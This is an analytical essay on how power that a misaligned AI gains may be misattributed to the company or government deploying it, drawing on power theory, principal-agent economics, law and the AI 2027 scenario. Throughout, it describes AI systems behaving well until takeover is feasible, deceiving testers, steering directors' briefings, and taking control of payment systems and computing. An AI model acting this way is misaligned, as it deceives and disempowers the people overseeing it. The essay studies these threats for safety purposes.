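# Misattributing AI-driven power gains to the firms or states deploying the AI

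## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People may misjudge who is gaining power from AI. An AI system that gains influence will usually do so while working for a company or government. Outsiders may then attribute the whole gain to that organisation, including any part the AI could use against the organisation's wishes. Rivals and regulators who make this mistake may focus on the wrong target.

Suppose a drug maker uses an AI system to choose which compounds to research, negotiate contracts with suppliers and hospitals, and plan the company's lobbying. The directors still sign everything. Within three years, the company's market share rises from 15 to 30 percent. Competitors complain to the antitrust authorities that the company is too powerful. A foreign government, worried about depending on it for medicines, pays a domestic firm to catch up, while the company's own government begins to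 call it a national champion. Now suppose the AI has goals the directors know nothing about, and has drafted the contracts so that much of the company's cash and computing passes through systems only the AI can operate. Nobody outside the company knows this, and perhaps nobody inside does. The directors respond to the pressure from competitors by giving the AI a larger budget and requiring fewer approvals.

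The company here is the *principal*, meaning the firm or government for which an AI system acts. The AI is a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues ends its principal does not share. By this definition, an AI that faithfully helps its owner crush every competitor is aligned, however bad that is for the competitors. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, draws the usual distinction, in which a bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, and misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not.

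Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has a mind. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. They describe this as a functional claim about the decisions a system makes and the resources it distributes, and they leave aside consciousness and personhood.

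### The four links

The claim is a chain:

1. An AI gains power while acting for a principal.
2. Outsiders record that power under the principal's name.
3. Observers therefore treat the principal as the threat, or as the asset.
4. Their response leaves AI-held power intact, or enlarges it.

*AI-held power* is the part of a principal's apparent power that the AI could use for ends the principal rejects and that the principal could not take back in time. In the drug company's case, this is the cash and computing that only the AI can operate, which may be much less than everything a 30 percent market share brings. *Misattribution* means counting AI-held power as the principal's own.

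The conclusion fails if any step in the argument fails. If the directors could recover everything the AI controls in an afternoon, there would be no AI-held power to miscount. If auditors kept track of what the AI can do without approval, they would attribute the power to the AI. Observers might also suspect the AI from the start. And a rival's sanctions might cut off the AI's resources along with the company's, in which case misattributing the power would do no harm.

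Someone who gives each of the four links an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold should give the whole chain only about 41 percent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out the broader case for danger from misaligned AI as six premises and multiplied their probabilities in the same way, which gave roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith raised that estimate to more than 10 percent the following year. The four links bear mostly on the fifth premise, that AI systems' power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity even though people try to correct it.

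### Why timing matters

Scholars of international relations use *balancing* for action that offsets another actor's growing power. A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by forming alliances. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the standard reasoning: no higher authority protects states, so they rely on their own strength, and when one grows more powerful, the others become alarmed and try to preserve their relative power. Firms do something similar. In the example, the foreign government's subsidy is internal balancing, and competitors who pooled their research against the company would be balancing externally.

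Rivals can balance against a growing power only until its lead is large enough to prevail over all of them combined. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for such a lead, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group thread that Katja Grace ran on the book, participants disagreed about whether even the United States had this advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities could have let it take over the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942.

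Once somebody holds a decisive strategic advantage, opposition fails by definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the only chance to stop a superintelligent AI would come before it reached that level.

In Carlsmith's account, a misaligned AI might go on behaving well long after its owner deployed it, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of detection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point about many systems at once in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He says all models behave well while takeover is impossible, since humans or other AIs would stop any model that rebelled alone. So the AI gives people the least reason to oppose it while opposition could still work. The visible actor in the meantime is the principal, with its sales and its lobbyists. If people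 use those years to fight the principal while AI-held power keeps growing, they may learn of their mistake too late to act on it.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that weaker systems would give some warning by grabbing for power clumsily enough to be caught, but expects fewer such incidents as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. The opposition itself could also do damage. Christiano lists a hot war among the shocks that might shift the balance of power towards the AIs, because people find it harder in wartime to notice problems with their AI systems and intervene.

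### Three situations that look alike

Outsiders see much the same thing no matter who is really in charge of a company that relies heavily on AI. Humans sign the filings, and the money arrives in the company's accounts. At least three different arrangements could look like this.

A human may gain power by using an obedient AI, in which case the power belongs to the human and it is right to blame them. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* depicts the head of an AI company doing this, whereas in one ending of the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, misaligned AIs escape all human control. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a head of state who pushes for military AI systems to put the leader's commands above the law.

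The human may instead wrongly believe that the AI is obedient. The drug company's directors are in this position, and they would sincerely tell a regulator that they were in control. Carlsmith argues that people deploy systems that seem useful, and wouldn't knowingly deploy one that plainly fails to do what they ask. But a system can do well in every test and still seek power in circumstances the tests didn't cover, and a capable one may know what the testers are looking for and supply it. Owners also find it harder to hold back when competitors already use such systems. Christiano imagines an economy in which AI systems run most investment firms, operate factories and handle complicated litigation before anything bad happens, while very few humans understand the most important domains.

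A person can also act as a willing front for an AI, knowing or suspecting that it has its own ends. Grace gives the example of Bob, who is considering a business-strategy AI. Bob suspects that if everyone keeps using such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. But the AI will make his business thrive, so he probably doesn't hesitate. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", so the outcome is both misuse and misalignment. A government could also be a willing front. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them achieve world domination. In the most extreme cases, which Carlsmith mentions, an AI works through a shell company or impersonates a human, and the front involves hardly any people.

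In a real organisation, an AI could be obedient to one insider and misaligned with everyone else. Forethought warns that someone might build an AI to be secretly loyal to one actor, like a human spy. The rest of the company would then wrongly believe that the AI was aligned with them.

An outsider who could tell these situations apart would respond differently to each. Removing a chief executive who commands an obedient AI removes the person whose goals it serves. Directors who have misjudged their AI are potential allies, because they would want to know about their mistake. Someone who knowingly acts as a front for an AI has something to lose if the truth comes out.

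The chain does not cover every way an organisation might escape human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states stay responsive to human needs largely because they depend on people for labour, taxes and military service, and that they could become less responsive as AI replaces those people. This could happen without any AI concealing anything. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by Andrew Critch, tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine agency causing it. In such cases there may be no hidden holder of power to overlook.

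### Where the idea comes from

No single work seems to argue for all four links. The parts of the argument come from people who were asking other questions.

One of the ideas behind the claim began as an analogy. In the 2014 reading group, Joshua Fox offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men had defeated empires of millions. Someone objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Several years later, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them.

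Kokotajlo (2020), who cautions that he is not a historian, develops the analogy in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. At the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. By opposing the Aztecs, the allies had strengthened the party that would rule them, but they knew the Spaniards were a separate party, so their opposition was misdirected without involving misattribution. Kokotajlo mentions in passing a detail that is closer to misattribution. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and his superiors sent an army to arrest him, yet his claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting him an audience and some respect.

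Rivals can credit a state with the success of one of its AI firms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about restraint between states that compete over powerful AI, cites research by Xiao on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's capabilities with the power of the American state. The AlphaGo case doesn't test whether observers would recognize when power belongs to an AI with its own goals rather than to the firm or state deploying it.

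*The Digital Gorilla* makes the legal version of the claim. It argues that earlier technologies mostly amplified the power of existing actors, as the printing press amplified speech, but that some AI systems now wield power themselves. Regulators who classify such systems as products, platforms or infrastructure may notice the concentrated power late or not at all. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write about law in liberal democracies, though, and their argument does not depend on the AI being misaligned or a foreign rival reacting.

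Other authors begin after people have noticed the AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a bargaining model of war to a conflict between AI and humanity and stresses how hard it would be to measure the AI's capabilities. In that model, each side knows who the other is. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* endorses a less orderly picture, in which an AI acts slowly and secretly without causing collective alarm, and humans fail to unite against it. The four-link claim adds that they may fail to unite because they are busy opposing one another's companies and governments.

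In the 2014 thread, Christiano had offered a guess about how they would do so, writing that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The comment treats the firm and its AI as one party. If they are two, the fourth link depends on whether the people who seize the firm's assets also take them out of the AI's control.

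## Telling an AI's power apart from its owner's

For the purpose of attributing power, a firm and its AI are two parties if some of the power that seems to be the firm's belongs to the AI. To tell when it does, we need an account of what it means for power to belong to anyone.

### Power and luck

Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, starts from the idea that A has power over B insofar as A can make B do something B would not have done anyway. A man who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right without him. A policeman does have power over drivers if he sends them left or right at a junction where most would otherwise go straight.

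Dahl measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't. Suppose the US Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president called for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he didn't. His appeal then gives him a power of 0.3 over that vote. Someone whose appeal wouldn't change the probability has a power of zero. Dahl had only people and their institutions in mind, but the measure works for any A that can act, and he points out that it doesn't depend on what A intends.

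He also asks who runs an imaginary XYZ Corporation. Whenever the president announces a policy, the top officials comply at once, but the head of sales turns out to have proposed every one of these policies to the president beforehand. If the head of sales were an AI, the case would resemble the drug company whose directors sign whatever their system drafts. The order of events is only a clue to who holds power, though, because a president who would have rejected any bad proposal is still running the company.

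Power is hardest to judge in people who always agree with the outcome. Dahl and two colleagues had ranked 34 senators by how much more often measures passed when each senator voted for them than against them. A "chameleon" with no views who always guessed the majority correctly would top this ranking, and a senator who copied the most powerful member would tie with that member. A board that approves everything its AI proposes has the same flawless record, from which we can't tell who would win a dispute. Dahl proposed looking at what senators did before the vote, but he doubted that anyone had enough such observations, even for a body as visible as the Senate.

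The political theorist Brian Barry would call what the chameleon has *luck*. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains that Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as how much that probability rises if you try. You have more power the more opposition you can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but that makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

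Keith Dowding built on this, though he and Barry later disagreed about the details. He defines an actor's power as its chance of getting what it wants, if it acts, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everybody else prefers. He calls some groups "systematically lucky" because their place in society brings them what they want without their having to act. A group that is only lucky can't respond when somebody challenges its interests, whereas a powerful group can. Dowding's *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003) defends this approach, which measures power by an actor's resources, against Barry's criticisms. In an interview with Zan Boag, he said that some people whom others call powerful, because of everything they get, have very few resources and are just lucky.

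### The divergence test

This suggests testing whether a firm would still get its way if its AI wanted something different. If it would, the power is the firm's, even if the AI does all the work. If the AI would prevail, the AI holds the power, and the firm gets its way only because the AI happens to want the same thing.

Suppose the drug company's directors want to end their hospital contracts, but the AI has its own reasons to continue them. If the directors can cancel the contracts and move the cash within a week, those contracts are part of the company's power. If only the AI can operate the payment systems, and it could keep spending for the year it would take to replace them, the directors control less than their accounts suggest.

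Dowding's definition needs narrowing before it can distinguish an AI's power from its owner's. A chief executive who lost the goodwill of every employee, banker and judge at once would prevail over nobody. The test therefore changes only the AI's wishes, and the principal keeps the support of its staff and the courts and the ability to switch the AI off.

The test also concerns what the AI could do, whatever its goals. A king's bodyguards can have power over the king even if they are all loyal. Similarly, a perfectly loyal AI might hold power that its owner could not take back. How much the owner should worry about that depends on whether the AI is misaligned.

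It also matters why the AI's goals match its owner's. An owner who can reliably retrain an AI until its goals match has power over those goals, and so has more than luck. An owner who bought a system whose goals happen to suit the business, and who cannot change them, is in Mexico's position.

Whether the AI or its owner holds power may differ from one matter to the next. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam they would rather have missed, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no way to say whether he or the police had more power, because no single scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. So it makes sense to say that a company's AI holds the payment systems but not the patents, but little sense to say that it has a fifth of the company's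 power. On some matters the AI and the company might each be able to block the other, so neither could get its way alone.

Lukes and Haglund reject the distinction between power and luck. They think that when a group's interests keep matching the outcome, chance can't plausibly be the whole explanation. They also think power need not be deliberate, so investors whose decisions put strangers out of work are exercising power over those people, whether or not the investors know it. Most of this is compatible with the divergence test, which doesn't depend on whether anybody meant to gain power.

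Their point that people's wishes may result from somebody else's power causes trouble for the test. The simplest example is deception through censorship. An AI that writes the directors' briefings might lead the directors to want what it wants. The directors' wishes would then never differ from the AI's, and the directors would go on getting everything they asked for. To catch this, the test would have to use the wishes the directors would have formed with information from elsewhere. Nobody can observe those directly, so the test gives a much less certain answer in such a company.

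### How a boss loses control without losing any rights

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in economic terms how this kind of gap arises. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely control. Executives may in turn dominate the board, and they often approve whatever the divisions send them.

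In their model, a principal hires an agent to find and carry out a project. There are at least three candidates, and at first neither side knows what any of them would bring. Some would turn out so badly that a person with no information would rather do nothing than pick at random. Both sides then investigate, and investigating takes effort. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. There are three possibilities:

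- If the principal has found out, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent recommends.
- If only the agent has found out, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than nothing.
- If neither has found out, nothing happens.

So the agent's choice prevails with probability (1 − E)e. In those cases he has real authority, although she could still legally refuse.

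The last parameter is congruence, a, which measures how well the agent's preferred project suits the principal. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and a is the probability that both sides prefer the same one. If they differ, the agent's preferred project earns the principal nothing. The probability that she ends up with such a project is therefore (1 − E)e(1 − a).

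The table compares two boards with the same legal rights. The values of E, e and a are invented for illustration. Profit is a share of the most the board could earn, before counting the cost of supervision.

| | Close supervision | Loose supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Board knows what the projects are worth (E) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Agent knows (e) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Agent's choice prevails | 0.05 | 0.76 |
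| Unwelcome result, if a = 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.038 |
| Expected profit, if a = 0.95 | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| Expected profit, if a = 0.10 | 90.5% | 27.6% |

The agent gets his way in one decision out of 20 under close supervision and in about three out of four under loose supervision. Yet the loosely supervising board gets a result it doesn't want in about one decision out of 26, and it could easily attribute those results to bad luck.

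The lightly supervising board's profits also fall by only about two and a half percentage points. If lighter supervision saves the directors more than that in time and effort, they are better off. They have no reason to complain and little reason to look into it. The difference between the two boards shows up only when interests diverge, which the divergence test can represent numerically by lowering a. If a falls to 0.10 and nobody changes how much they investigate, the closely supervising board still earns 90.5 percent of the maximum, while the other earns 27.6 percent.

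An agent's success also weakens the principal's supervision of him. In the model, the benefit to the principal of investigating a little more is proportional to 1 − ae. With a at 0.95, this is 0.525 when the agent knows half the time and 0.0975 when he knows 95 percent of the time, so a board gains less than a fifth as much from checking the better-informed agent a little more. The agent investigates more when the principal interferes less, because his proposals are more likely to go through. An AI may have no such motive, but the board's incentive to check its work is the same however the AI came by its knowledge.

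The board also has to guess the value of a. Years of agreeable proposals will raise its estimate, but a misaligned AI that behaves well while it is weak, as Carlsmith and Christiano describe, would produce the same history.

Aghion and Tirole list several things that give subordinates more real authority, and at least two seem likely to apply to AI. One is overload, since a boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. In their model, a well-run firm even takes on more subordinates than the boss can comfortably supervise, because this convinces the subordinates that their initiative won't be wasted. The other is urgency. The sooner an opportunity expires, the less carefully the boss checks a proposal, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves it without checking. A system that produced hundreds of proposals a day, each of which had to go out within the hour,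 would create both conditions.

A subordinate may also have reasons to withhold information from the boss. In the model, he gains from giving her information that makes her own investigation easier only if the chance that her preferred project also suits him is greater than e. If e is 0.95, he gains only if their preferences almost always agree.

Outsiders have even less to go on than the board. Legal powers are the same in both columns of the table, and profits are nearly the same. Outsiders don't see how long the directors spent on a proposal, or how many they sent back. They also can't easily tell whether directors approved a proposal out of ignorance or deliberate restraint. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. Such a boss approves nearly everything and is still in control. Similarly, Lukes and Haglund argue that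 the United States showed its power by *not* ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change. An observer who assumed every approval was a rubber stamp would credit the AI with power that its owner still had.

### What the model leaves out

Aghion and Tirole's model is about information, not disobedience. The agent may recommend what suits him, but he never refuses an order, and a principal who has learned the facts always makes the decision she prefers. In the simple version, the worst he can do to her is waste an opportunity. So the 0.76 in the table measures real authority rather than AI-held power, because the loosely supervising directors might still be able to read the files and take back all of that authority.

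One extension of the model comes closer. The agent may start a project without asking, and the principal can stop it later, but only at some loss to herself. She stops it only if letting it run would be worse for her. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeaching a president or replacing managers through a takeover. A principal who can bear the loss from withdrawing the delegation keeps a check on the agent even if she never uses it, because he has to avoid projects bad enough to provoke her. As that loss grows, the check weakens and the agent's real authority gradually becomes AI-held power.

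An owner may have lost control of its AI in two ways. Its directors may not know what the AI is doing, in which case they can recover by finding out. Or they may know but be unable to reverse it, and then they need some other source of strength, such as the courts, the police or a second set of computers. The first problem can turn into the second, more serious one, because directors who aren't looking won't notice that reversal is getting harder.

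### Instrument or actor

If power belongs to whoever would prevail in a disagreement, an AI could in principle have some. Many writers on AI and power nonetheless treat AI as a means for people to hold power over other people. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) does so for most of his examples. For example, courts in several parts of the United States have used one company's software to predict who will reoffend, so the company's chief executive can influence bail decisions in all of them by preferring one definition of fairness to another. Previously, no single person could do that without going through legislatures or courts. The software makes the executive more powerful, and it is correct to attribute that power to the company.

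However, Lazar thinks the people who design or deploy a system have the power only as long as they effectively control it. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale they cannot control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. Roughly, he thinks A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. He expects that as people come to rely on large and inscrutable models, power will increasingly lie with the models more than with the people who deploy them.

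Lazar's condition about effective control is close to the divergence test, but his own example fits it poorly. He calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. They certainly affect what users believe, but he also observes that developers govern users through these models by training them to refuse certain requests. If a company can change what its chatbot refuses whenever it likes, the company still holds that power over users.

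The same difficulty affects *The Digital Gorilla*'s proposal to count some AI systems as actors in their own right. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call something an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. By this standard, a fraud-detection system that freezes bank accounts might well be an actor, but a market is not, because it has no unified system that produces decisions.

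The word "others" doesn't separate the bank's customers, who can't override the fraud detector, from the bank, which can switch it off. In one of the paper's own cases, the British government used an algorithm in 2020 to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, who individually could do nothing about it. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments. The algorithm had enormous influence over the students but couldn't resist the government. Counting it as an actor may help regulators see how much depends on it, but in the sense that matters for misattribution, its power belonged to the government.

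Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues partly concede this when they describe AI's legitimacy as borrowed entirely from the people and institutions that deploy it. But they also describe how owners might gradually lose the ability to withdraw an AI. Organisations redesign their procedures around the system, staff become expert in working with it, and other software comes to depend on it, until removing it would be highly disruptive. The AI becomes harder to stop without having to plan anything. If it is misaligned, it could later exploit a dependence that its owner built for ordinary business reasons.

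### What principal-agent theory can settle

Aghion and Tirole's paper belongs to a large economic literature on principals and agents, which several writers have tried to apply to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggested using the theory of contracts that cannot cover every situation. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds the common law of agency, which deals with people who act on another's behalf. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that economists had already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals.

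The sharpest dispute has been over how much an AI agent could gain at its principal's expense. Economists use the term *agency rent* for anything an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to secure its work. For a human employee this could be extra pay or an easier life, and for an AI it might be extra computing power. Christiano had described futures in which AI systems gradually accumulate influence while working for people. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson took this to mean that people would lose disastrously to their own agents, and he thought that prediction conflicted with economists' findings.

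Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* replies to Hanson and quotes Hanson's main illustration, a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom. Hanson sees no obvious reason why the child would be worse off for choosing more capable agents.

Even if Hanson is right about that, the question of power remains open. A kingdom can prosper under an able regent while the monarch loses any chance of overruling him. Christiano's answer was similar. In his view, the AI systems would collectively grow richer and people's share of influence would shrink, which would matter if the two sides later came into conflict. He did not think this shift required unusually large rents or people becoming poorer in absolute terms.

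Armstrong objected that the economic models assume somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be possible against a very capable AI. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. But they would first have to notice the problem, and the loosely supervising board in the table had very few signs of one.

The debate left the theory with a fairly modest role. It supports the expectation that an agent with private information and somewhat different aims will gain something from its position, but it gives no general estimate of how much, because the results depend heavily on the details of the task. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when agents compete for the work, as they might if an owner could easily switch to another AI.

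The theory is also of little use for the case that worries people most. Its models rarely include an agent more capable than the principal, and most assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A model with that assumption excludes harmful surprises from the start, so it can't be evidence that none will occur. The models also usually end when the agent finishes the task, so they leave out whatever an AI might do afterwards with the money or computing power it had gained.

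## How an AI's power comes to be recorded under its owner's name

The money and computing power that an AI gains through its work must be held in someone else's name. Auditors, statisticians and intelligence agencies count what companies and countries have, so they attribute whatever the AI could do with those resources to the company or country, if they record it at all.

### What the AI gains and what outsiders see

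The drug company's AI decides which compounds to research and what prices to offer. Each decision is small, but together they determine where the company's laboratories and suppliers will be in five years. Outsiders can look up the results, which are recorded as the company's patents, sales and 30 percent market share. If a defence ministry let an AI choose its drones, the results would be recorded in a similar way, because published counts of military strength list drones by country.

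An AI that can pay suppliers and agree to contracts can commit a company's money years ahead. The main public record of this is the company's accounts. The international framework for financial reporting defines an asset as an economic resource the company controls, meaning that it can direct the resource's use and obtain the benefits. But it says this control usually comes from legal rights the company can enforce. An auditor who finds a bank account in the company's name and confirms its balance with the bank has no obvious reason to ask whether anyone except the AI could make a payment from it.

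Control of software is even harder to see from outside. An AI that runs a company's cybersecurity decides who can log in, including whether people who might want to switch it off can do so. It may also operate data centres or power plants. These appear in the company's capital spending, or in estimates of how much of the world's computing power each company and country owns, and those figures are the same whoever controls access to the systems.

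An AI's influence leaves the least trace when it acts through advice. If a minister asks an AI how to vote and follows its answer, the vote is recorded under her name. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who ostensibly make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI assistants before they face AI agents working alone. Such a team's work would still carry the human member's name, even if the AI had shifted it away from the values people would have expressed by themselves. The team might still win because it is faster.

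The AI does not hold all of this power. A minister who can tell bad advice from good keeps real authority over her vote. A court can help a company recover its money, though perhaps not quickly enough if the company has lost access to its servers.

### Why the law looks for an owner

According to Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* (2018), robots are property under current law and lack the legal status to sue or be sued. Someone with a grievance has to find a person or an organisation behind the machine.

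Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than AI companies do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. "Person" here includes companies and governments but not computer programs, which a comment classes as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

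Treating an AI as a tool can leave a company bound by the AI's acts where it wouldn't be bound by an employee's. A purchasing manager who signs a contract without permission binds his employer only under certain conditions, such as when the employer gave the other side reason to believe he could sign. Those limits don't apply to a tool, because it has no authority to exceed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A court might still set such a contract aside, for example because of a mistake, but it would start by treating the contract as the company's.

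The corresponding rules for governments are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the actions of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. It is responsible even if they disobey instructions, as long as they were acting in their official capacity. Private conduct counts as the state's if the people involved acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

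The Articles were written for people and organisations, so an AI would normally count as equipment of the ministry or army using it. If an air force's AI bombed a building against its commanders' orders, the bombing would most likely still be an act of the state. A state would not be responsible for a private company's AI merely because the company had its headquarters there.

These rules are useful because they give victims someone to claim against and give owners a reason to take precautions, even owners who would rather disown what their AI did. But when a court holds a company to a contract its AI made, it is deciding who must pay, so people are wrong to treat the ruling as a finding that the company could have stopped the AI.

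Property law has a similar tendency. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that ownership has historically depended on tracing things to people, and that the law can reassign abandoned property when nobody can trace its owner. Fagan thinks AI systems that copy themselves and do business independently will complicate this. But if an AI's assets could no longer be traced to their original owner, the customary response would be to find them a new one.

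### Companies run by software

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks that software can already get most of what legal personhood offers by controlling a company. He first proposed this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American type of firm whose owners, called members, govern it through a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

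1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can then own property, make contracts and go to court, and no human being is left inside it to overrule the software.

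The last step is the controversial one. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time with no members. New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member, but Virginia doesn't. One state that allowed memberless LLCs would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it.

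In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) also doubts that the statutes allow memberless LLCs, but accepts a variant in which the founder sets up two companies, makes each the sole member of the other, and then leaves both. Bayern offers an alternative in case courts insist on human members. The founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members for a nominal fee, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the company would have human owners who could not change it.

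Bayern considers these ordinary consequences of letting people design their own companies, which would still have to obey regulators. LoPucki finds them alarming. An algorithm is property, but one that controls a company has an identity under which it can trade, get rich and hire people to open bank accounts or appear in court. Customers might not be able to tell the company from one run by humans. Most American states did not ask who owned a company when they registered it, so they couldn't have told the police which companies had no human in control. Congress passed an ownership-disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it. Reyes (2021) reports that several states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that run entirely on code.

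Investigators who came across such a company would probably assume that someone was hiding behind it and search for a person who didn't exist. But an AI that already works inside a large firm has less need for such a company, since the firm's name, credit and lawyers are more useful than an unknown LLC's. The company would matter more if the AI wanted somewhere to move its employer's money.

### A worked example: AI 2027

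AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows an AI that gains power under its owner's name for almost the entire story. The scenario is not evidence. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but they compare predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They also assume that the AI is misaligned and that attempts to fix it fail.

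In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, follows. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Somebody leaks their memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. The table follows the scenario's "race" ending from that vote onward.

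| | What the AI controls | What the US government believes | What China sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2027 | Much of OpenBrain's daily work, and its cybersecurity | The AI may be misaligned and the company is becoming too powerful, but the new committee provides oversight | An American company two months ahead, with an AI that may have gone rogue |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designed to serve its own ends, designs most of its own monitoring, lobbies, helps with weapons research and advises senior officials | America is about to beat China | An America that could soon bring down the Chinese government, using an AI that may be misaligned |
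| 2028 | All of OpenBrain's computing power, new factory zones and a growing part of the military | The economy is booming, and only Agent-5 can counter terrifying new Chinese weapons | Much the same in reverse, because China's own AIs tell its leaders so |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival | Diplomacy has ended the arms race | Diplomacy has ended the arms race |

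In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The government's first public statement after the leak shifts the problem from the AI to the firm. The newspaper headline was about an AI out of control, but the White House announces that *OpenBrain* was out of control and that the government has now fixed this.

The exact point at which the power becomes AI-held matters. In December 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off if they tried, so by the definition used here much of its influence still belongs to its principal. A few months later, they can no longer switch it off. Output is soaring and officials are delighted both before and after this change, so no figure in the national accounts would show it.

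China's leader is only partly fooled. Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with arguments that the American AI is misaligned, and he offers large concessions for a pause. Washington refuses because it thinks it is winning. Even in a story written to end in disaster, a rival government can suspect both the AI and the state behind it.

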